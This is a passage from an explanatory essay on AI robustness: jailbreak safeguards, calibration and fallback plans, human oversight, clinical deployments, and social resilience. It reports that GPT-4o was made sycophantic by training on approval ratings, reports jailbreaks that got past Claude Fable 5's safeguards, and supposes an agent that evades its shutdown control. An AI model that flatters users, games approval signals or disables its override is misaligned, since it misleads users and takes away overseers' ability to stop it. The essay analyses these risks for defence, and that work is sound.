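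Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on this system, and none found one method that produced answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

Anthropic accepted a much greater loss of usefulness when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company initially blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, including people's questions about their own lab results. An update in August reduced the number of diverted queries by about 85%, but the model still does not handle requests in virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for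 much of their work.

Anthropic made a similar trade-off in cybersecurity. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

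Better training can make a model refuse more harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. In OpenAI's own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. The model still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, which is a large share for a single safeguard, though OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring.

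### Is improving resistance enough?

On one reading of this evidence, resistance is improving quickly and several layers of defence together are good enough. Experts now need hours rather than minutes to break the safeguards of some models, and the best filters rarely interfere with ordinary use. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found involves a known class of attack for which defences already exist.

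How much protection layered defences add depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a model's own refusals, a filter and later account monitoring each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if every layer misses the same attacks, one in ten does. Attackers will look for methods that defeat all the layers at once. Developers seldom publish enough to show where their systems fall between these two figures.

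On a strict reading, no present system meets UNESCO's principle, which asks for systems without vulnerabilities to attack. The highest-ranked image classifier on CIFAR-10 misclassifies more than a quarter of test images under attack, and government testers successfully attacked every language model covered by their 2025 report. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

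The strict reading is factually correct, but it makes a poor rule. No system meets it, so it cannot help anyone choose between a model that costs $58 to break and one that costs over $14,000. The AI Act's word "appropriate" allows such a choice, but it is meaningful only if the developer states which attackers the system should withstand, how much time, money and skill they have, and what harm would follow if they succeeded. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break may deter a casual attacker but would not deter a state weapons programme.

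Nobody has yet agreed on how to state this. Anthropic judged the jailbreak behind the June suspension to be minor, because less capable models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak, while the government had considered it serious enough for export controls. The company has since proposed to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
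- how many harmful tasks it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others could obtain it.

These scores could partly serve the purpose that ε serves for images, but a developer that grades its own failures has an incentive to score them low. The proposal is still a draft, which Anthropic is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Even strong safeguards on one company's model prevent only the harm that attackers could not do with a less protected model. If Claude Fable 5 refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI's cheapest cybersecurity jailbreak cost $24.

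## Fallback plans, error estimates and the ability to stop

No system withstands every attack or every change in conditions, so the European guidelines call for error estimates and a fallback plan. An error estimate often triggers the fallback plan.

A system with a fallback plan estimates the chance that its answer is wrong. If that chance exceeds a threshold, the system hands control to a fixed rule or a person, or stops completely. Somebody then has to act before the error causes harm. An X-ray classifier that is only 60% confident might withhold its answer and send the image to a radiologist, who has to read it before the patient goes home.

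A weakness at any step limits the whole plan. Suppose the estimate flags 80% of the classifier's errors, 95% of the flagged images reach a radiologist in time, and the radiologist corrects 70% of those. The fallback then corrects 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 53%, of the errors. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the checklist from the 2019 guidelines, which includes questions about whether developers had defined thresholds for triggering a fallback and whether they had tested the fallback. A proper test would include the staff, for example by slipping known errors into the radiologists' queue and counting how many they catch.

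### Calibration and selective prediction

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use, is the expected calibration error. It sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each group:

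ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub>/N) × |accuracy<sub>m</sub> − confidence<sub>m</sub>|

If a classifier is right on 90% of the 600 images to which it assigns 90% confidence, but on only half of the 400 to which it assigns 70%, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

A fallback needs confidence scores that rank correct answers above wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every image and is right on 90% of them has a calibration error of zero, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. AUC can measure this ranking too, with correct and wrong answers in place of sick and healthy patients.

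In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to balance the cost of errors against the cost of declining to answer. Two figures describe the result, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives both as simple counts:

Coverage = answers given / all cases

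Selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

Developers should report them together, because a system can reach a very low selective risk by answering almost nothing.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier reads 1,000 X-rays. It is 99% confident on 400 of them, 95% on 240, 85% on 200, 70% on 100 and 60% on 60. We should expect 4, 12, 30, 30 and 24 errors in these groups, or 100 in total. Suppose also that a radiologist errs on 10% of the images referred to them, whichever group the images come from.

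| Refer images below | Referred | Coverage | Classifier's errors | Selective risk | Radiologist's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 0 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 65% confidence | 60 | 94% | 76 | 8.1% | 6 | 82 |
| 80% confidence | 160 | 84% | 46 | 5.5% | 16 | 62 |
| 90% confidence | 360 | 64% | 16 | 2.5% | 36 | 52 |
| 97% confidence | 600 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 60 | 64 |
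| Everything | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 100 | 100 |

The classifier's own error rate keeps falling as the threshold rises, but the total number of errors rises again above 90%. Beyond that point, the hospital is referring images to the radiologist that the classifier reads better. A vendor that reported only selective risk would make the 97% threshold look best.

The example is optimistic in two ways. First, images that confuse the classifier may also be hard for people. If the radiologist erred on 20% of the referred images, the 90% threshold would leave 88 errors instead of 52. Second, the example assumes that the classifier is well calibrated. If it stated 95% confidence for the images it gets right 85% of the time, the same threshold would refer only 160 images, and 46 of the classifier's errors would go unreviewed instead of 16. A hospital that collects confirmed diagnoses can correct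 such a bias by moving the threshold, but this doesn't help if the scores rank the images badly.

### How well language models estimate their own errors

Language models can state their confidence in words, but they usually overstate it. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, they reported 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. This is a problem for fallback plans that rely on stated confidence, because fallbacks matter most on hard cases.

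Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically impossible to answer. Models were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that a guesser would get by always stating 25% confidence, and the worst scored 0.367.

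But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right on 70% of questions and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.21, worse than the guesser. Some of the five models may therefore be better calibrated than their scores suggest.

An AI model's confidence can far exceed its success rate on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. For the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of success, but it resolved only 9 (10.3%). Solving nine open problems is impressive, but the estimates were far too high to be useful as probabilities. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates probably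 widened the gap, because this favours problems whose difficulty the model underestimated.

The ranking was still useful, with an AUC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. In selective prediction terms, a 75% threshold gives 20% coverage and 76% selective risk. The ranking helps a mathematician decide what to try first, but a 76% error rate would be unacceptable in a hospital.

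A model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. The equivalent rate for two Gemini 4 models is 4%, but this should be read alongside the share of questions they answered, because a model that refused nearly every question could match it. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

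The method of estimating confidence also matters. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small model Qwen-7B answered science questions, and the researchers kept the 80% of answers with the highest confidence. The error rate among these was 36.9% when confidence came from the average probability of the words in the answer, and 27.1% when it came from the model checking its own answer. On questions about common misconceptions, the same change reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%.

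Occasionally, a model's confidence is higher when its answers are less accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports this pattern for three of six models on a narrow task, judging a writer's age. For those models, a fallback that sends low-confidence answers to a person for review would have sent the better answers and let the worse ones through. A developer therefore has to test the confidence score on the task where the fallback will use it.

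Overconfidence also affects whether a model attempts a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high, so the models took on work they could not do. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective after seeing their failures, and earned more. Others, such as GPT-4.1, hardly changed.

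### The person who takes over

Even with a perfect threshold for referring cases to a person, that person may get them wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* of −0.23). Combinations were most promising where people outperform the AI, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study. Giving people the final decision lowers performance where they are worse than the AI, according to *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024).

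The comparison is strict because a team can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the AI. The experiments also predate current models, and a radiologist who reads only the referred images has a different job from one who sees every answer and decides whether to overrule it. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that adding a person always makes a system safer.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced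 readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Such a bias could undo much of the benefit of referral. At the 90% threshold in the example above, the classifier is wrong on 84 of the 360 referred images. If the radiologist saw its answers and resisted the wrong ones only 45.5% of the time, about 46 of those errors would remain. The total number of errors would then be 62 instead of 52, even if the radiologist read the other 276 images perfectly. This estimate is rough because the mammogram ratings had more than two categories. The simplest remedy is to hide the classifier's answer until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

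*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably help. Training might reduce this automation bias. In a simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who were further along in their training showed much less of it, though the sample was small.

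Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not, so the physicians with help were probably not copying its assessments. The trial does not show how often they would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

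People and AI can also complement each other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and machines made different errors. Those differences can disappear if doctors see the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis.

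### Utah's acne pilot

A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that an AI from the company Nolla Health may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
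|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | The rest, until 5 October 2027 | Reviews a sample weekly |

The physician can prevent a bad prescription only in stage 1. In the later stages, review can catch an error only after the patient may have started treatment. This schedule is defensible for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm before a mistake is corrected, but it would be reckless for a drug whose first dose could kill. The pilot excludes oral medication and severe acne, and the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments.

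A test on 100 patients is small. If 1% of prescriptions were harmful, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 included no harmful ones. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about 20 of the 500 prescriptions in stage 2, and how serious those disagreements are matters more than how many there are.

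Another Utah pilot also sets performance conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The AI must also pass a patient to a clinician at any stage if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania, or if the patient asks. This handoff rule is closer to selective prediction, because difficult cases keep going to a person however well the system performs on average.

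Critics object to the whole approach. The state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend an earlier pilot of AI prescription renewals, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but continuous review by a tired or deferential physician may catch fewer errors than close study of a good sample. As a further safeguard, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from excluding liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service, which gives the company a financial reason to find errors that the sample misses.

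### What a fallback assumes

Every fallback depends on four assumptions: someone or something notices the failure, there is time to act, a safe state exists, and the system does not resist being stopped. These assumptions hold fairly well for the X-ray classifier but are much less likely to hold for an agent that works for many hours, such as one that moves a hospital's patient records to a new database overnight.

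A confidence threshold catches only the errors that the classifier makes with low confidence, and in the example above 16 errors had a confidence of 95% or more. An unfamiliar scanner might cause many more such errors, and an attacker can search for them. The hospital therefore needs other triggers, such as a check on the scanner model and a comparison with later diagnoses.

An agent's errors are harder to spot because later work builds on them. If it merges the records of two patients with the same name, every later step may run smoothly. The agent's own confidence may not help detect the mistake. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after each action in a set of software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may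 do better.

Outside emergencies, time is rarely a problem for the classifier because an X-ray can wait in a queue. But an agent that acts every two seconds will take 150 more actions in the five minutes a technician takes to respond to an alert. The hospital can give the technician time by making the agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible, such as deleting the old records. Too many requests for approval would again lead people to click "yes" without checking.

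The classifier also has an obvious safe state, which is to give no answer. The radiologists then read the images as they did before, if the hospital still employs enough of them. But stopping the agent halfway could leave some prescriptions in the old database and some in the new one, which might be more dangerous than letting it finish. Engineers have to build the safe state for an agent in advance, with regular checkpoints and a way to undo each step.

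The classifier only returns a label and a number, so it cannot interfere with its off switch, but an agent with access to the hospital's computers might be able to. A shutdown would stop the agent from completing its task, so if it strongly pursues completion, it could try to get around the shutdown even if its operators never intended that. The OECD calls for a way to override AI systems, but an override is of little use if the system can disable it. The hospital should therefore keep the stop control where the agent cannot change it, for instance in a separate account that can cancel the agent's access, and should test the control while the agent is running.

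## Social robustness

Sending difficult X-rays to a radiologist is a workable fallback for a classifier only if the hospital still employs radiologists with time to read them, which testing the classifier cannot establish. The requirement in the European guidelines for robustness from a social perspective covers such conditions. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, take this requirement to mean that a system must be both well engineered and fit for purpose where people use it.

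On that reading, a system is socially robust if it keeps working safely among the people, organisations and institutions around it. The four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's account still apply. The target becomes an outcome for people, such as the share of pneumonia patients who receive treatment, and the modifiers include staff shortages, slow internet connections and users who misread an answer.

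### One idea spread over four requirements

Four of the guidelines' seven requirements contain parts of social robustness:

- human agency and oversight, which asks that people understand a system well enough to question it and step in;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, which includes consulting the people a system affects, both before and after its launch;
- societal and environmental well-being, which asks developers to monitor effects on social relationships, attachment and mental health;
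- accountability, which covers audits, reports of harm and redress.

This division makes some sense, because a trade union and an auditor look for different problems, but it means nobody has to follow a case from beginning to end. A hospital could meet all four requirements by assigning a radiologist to oversee its classifier, consulting patients, studying the effect on jobs and opening a complaints office. Patients with suspicious X-rays could still wait three months for an appointment.

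The AI Act requires providers to consider users' likely training and working environment. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The Act addresses broader effects on society mostly in provisions on voluntary codes of conduct, so this aspect of social robustness has the weakest legal backing.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

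The best-known field study of these problems concerns diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if doctors do not catch it early. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported in 2020 that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to respond. Google's system identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

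In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how 11 Thai clinics used a deep learning system. Over eight months, they watched nurses carry out screenings and interviewed them about the work.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid leave. Nurses were annoyed when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. Clinics also had to upload the images to remote servers, and one nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at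 a clinic that completed only ten screenings in its first two hours.

Refusing a poor image is a form of selective prediction, and a cautious one. The trouble lay in what happened to the patient afterwards. Suppose 100 people with serious eye disease come for screening. The system rejects the images of 20 and detects 91% of the other 80, which is about 73 people. If half of the 20 make the trip to a specialist, who diagnoses them all, the programme finds 83 of the 100. If all 20 make the trip, it finds 93. Raising the system's sensitivity from 91% to 95% would add only about three people, while solving the travel problem would add ten. (These figures are invented, apart from the approximate rejection rate and sensitivity.)

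The research team eventually changed the referral rule instead of the software. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's records, so patients travelled only if a specialist thought it necessary. This spared patients journeys and missed work, but it took more of the specialists' time, and the shortage of that time had led Thailand to try AI.

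The clinics also benefited in ways that an accuracy test would not have measured. Beede and colleagues found that doctors often dismissed nurses' readings of the images. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Several nurses hoped the system's results would support their judgement, and others wanted to use it to improve their own skills.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the failures to a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, and argues that nurses and patients could have prevented them. That is only partly right. Engineers could have found out how often the system rejected photographs without interviewing anyone, by running it on a few hundred photographs from the clinics. But they could not have learned from the photographs which patients could afford a second trip.

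Accuracy results from the same national programme were good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. The two were about equally good at identifying patients without sight-threatening disease.

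The trial provides limited evidence about the programme as a whole. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the trial didn't test the system without them. It also measured detection, which helps a patient only if treatment follows. Even a screening tool that works perfectly can shift the queue from screening to follow-up care. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for eye disease, unusable images or poor vision. If Thailand met its 60% target and the same share needed referral, there would be about 850,000 referrals a year, or roughly 17 per retinal specialist every working day. Other eye doctors could see many of these patients, and the share might be lower nationally.

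### Safety as a property of the whole arrangement

Researchers call a system "sociotechnical" when its results depend on people and machines together. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces many failures to abstraction, the engineer's habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Abstraction makes it possible to build software, but it is a mistake when the property that matters, here fairness, depends on what the engineer left out.

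"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five traps in work on fairness, most of which also apply to safety. A team falls into the framing trap when it defines the system too narrowly. For example, a team building an AI tool to screen for diabetic eye disease in Thailand might consider only the image and the diagnosis, even though the journey to a specialist determines who gets treated. The portability trap is to assume that a tool built for one setting will suit another. The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can settle a contested idea. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, and the solutionism trap is to assume that the solution must be technology. Paying for patients' transport might have prevented more blindness in Thailand than the screening tool did, although nobody seems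 to have compared the two.

Using AI may already be weakening some fallback plans by eroding the skills of the people who would take over. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, during colonoscopies. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients could explain part of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, the centres became less robust to an AI outage even though the software had not changed. The Expert Group's assessment list asks about deskilling under societal well-being, separately from its questions about fallback plans.

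*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of accidents in aerospace, nuclear power and other industries. It treats safety as an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts of a system interact, so a system can hurt someone even when every component meets its specification. An analyst therefore starts from a hazard, such as a patient with serious eye disease going home without a diagnosis, and then identifies everyone who could prevent it, what each would need to know, and whether they have the authority to act. In the Thai clinics, nurses could see that a rejected image looked healthy, but the original protocol gave them no way to act on that.

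A weakness of this approach is that the system has no natural boundary. An analyst can trace a missed diagnosis to the lighting, the clinic's budget, the national shortage of specialists or the way medical schools recruit, and a developer can hardly be responsible for all of these. Starting from a specific hazard limits the analysis to people who could realistically have prevented it, but someone still has to decide where to stop.

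Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, apply similar ideas to systems that produce text, images or sound. They propose evaluation at three layers: the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on the broader systems in which it is embedded. For misinformation, an evaluator would measure how often a model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether public trust in information declines. The great majority of the existing evaluations they reviewed dealt only with capability.

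Their scheme has no separate layer for the organisation running a system, although most of the problems in Thailand arose at that level. This matters less for a chatbot on a private phone, because there may be no clinic, nurse or manager between the company and the user.

### Effects on users at scale

A chatbot that can identify a medical problem may still fail to help the person asking about it. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with about 95% accuracy when researchers gave them complete descriptions. When volunteers described the same kind of problem in their own words, the volunteers got worse results than people using a Google search. The difference came from how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so a useful medical chatbot has to ask about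 them, and tests that use complete descriptions leave out this hardest part of the task.

Users are sometimes happy with harmful answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

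Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

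The company had several kinds of test, and each missed the problem or failed to stop the release:

| Test | Result | Why the update still went out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests able to block a release | No reported obstacle | They mostly concerned malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | Approval counted in its favour |
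| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval |

The user trial was the weakest safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. An independent test would have needed to measure something other than approval, such as whether the model still disagreed with a user who proposed to stop taking prescribed medicine.

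A small trial would also have been likely to miss rare harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a model seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, it would harm 5,000 people across the whole service, but a trial with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of including none of them.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, has a section against sycophancy, so by that standard the episode was a mild case of misalignment. OpenAI recovered successfully because it noticed the problem within days and had an earlier version to return to. It has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics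 look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

Withdrawing a model is harder once people have grown attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. Some of those who objected missed a useful tool, but others described losing a companion. A plan for withdrawing such a model has to consider the people who depend on it.

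Lawsuits against Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters, allege much more serious harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots, that it had drawn him into sexual conversations, and that the company had offered a dangerously designed product to children without adequate safeguards. Two Texas families sued that December. One family alleged that after a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy with children who kill their parents.

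In May 2025 a judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations that November. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Lawsuits also reveal the worst cases but not how common they are, so we can't use them to estimate the risk an average teenager faced.

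The allegations show how little a technical test would help here. A character that remembers its role and keeps a user talking for hours performs well by the usual standards of entertainment software. If the families are right, the same performance was dangerous for a lonely or distressed child. A robustness test for such a product should cover these users whenever the company can expect them, even if its terms of service exclude them. The 2019 European guidelines warned of harm to attachment and mental health and called for careful monitoring, but they did not specify who should do it or what findings should lead a company to act.

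### When many organisations depend on the same system

Some risks appear only when we consider many users together. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a classifier with a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they use different classifiers that fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same month is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same classifier from the same server, the chance is 1%, and all 100 hospitals lose it at once. The average number of failures is one a month in both cases. An assessor who tested the classifier at a single hospital would find no difference between them.

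The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, predicts that safeguards on AI systems will fail to prevent some incidents. It therefore discusses societal resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its suggested measures include strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, screening orders for synthetic DNA, teaching people to judge what they read, and building institutions that can respond to new threats. The report notes that evidence on how well such measures work is still limited.

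The evidence for teaching people to spot false news is mixed. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested a short set of tips for recognising it. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% in a highly educated sample in India, but had no measurable effect in a rural part of northern India. The headlines used in the study predate convincing AI-generated text and video. People can often evade tools that detect AI-generated content by paraphrasing a text or removing a hidden watermark.

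DNA screening has been easier to measure. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that many of the new sequences got past DNA suppliers' screening software. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is a large improvement, but it protects only against people who order from companies that screen.

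The most useful evidence about recovery comes from a failure that did not involve AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Most large US airlines were back to normal within a few days, but Delta cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days. The same failure did much more damage to Delta than to its competitors, so the difference must have come largely from the airlines' own systems and preparations.

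An AI developer can reduce some of these risks, for example by releasing updates to a few customers at a time, but it cannot keep paper records for a hospital, train spare staff or ensure that a country has more than one supplier. Those tasks fall to the organisations that use AI and to governments, which the seven requirements address only indirectly.

### Can anyone test social robustness?

One argument for testing is that most of the failures above left measurable traces. Beede and colleagues could count rejected images. Clinics could record how many referred patients attend an appointment, and chatbot companies can measure how often a model endorses a plainly bad plan. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says that success in a controlled setting does not guarantee success in clinics, and recommends monitoring after launch because patients and surroundings change. By the time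 it was published, the eye-screening system had screened more than 200,000 patients.

Such measures are proxies, since each stands in for an outcome that is harder to observe:

| Layer | Possible proxy | Failure it could reveal | Failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | How often a model agrees with a harmful plan | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Dependence that builds up over months |
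| Organisation | Share of referred patients who see a specialist | Thai patients who could not travel | Patients who never came for screening |
| Society | Time to restore services in a practice outage | Dependence on one supplier | A shock that nobody rehearsed |

A company that knows the proxy can also improve it without improving the outcome. For example, clinics could raise attendance by referring only patients who live nearby. Using several proxies and changing them occasionally makes this harder.

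The opposing view is that social robustness is a property of governance rather than of any system. The Thai case supports this, because the same software served patients better after researchers changed the referral rule. Urquhart and colleagues observe that EU law treats trustworthiness as risk management, an idea closer to social institutions than to individual attitudes. They quote Craig Mundie of Microsoft, who wrote that "making something trustworthy requires a social infrastructure as well as solid engineering". Dacon (2023), in *Are You Worthy of My Trust?*, adds that AI's harms to society may be too complex for anyone to quantify fully.

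People also disagree about what counts as harm. Some parents would welcome a chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager every evening, and others would consider that comfort harmful. Measurement cannot settle this disagreement, so a legitimate decision needs a procedure that gives the affected people a say.

Both arguments are sound up to a point. The quantifiable part of a harm still matters when the rest can't be quantified, and a company could use the word "governance" to avoid publishing any figures. For the person and the organisation, a provider can state the target and tolerance and test them in a realistic trial, as long as the claim names the setting. A result from Chiang Mai would provide little evidence about a clinic in Berlin with different staff and referral rules. For society, no single provider has a result to report, although governments can run drills and collect incident reports.

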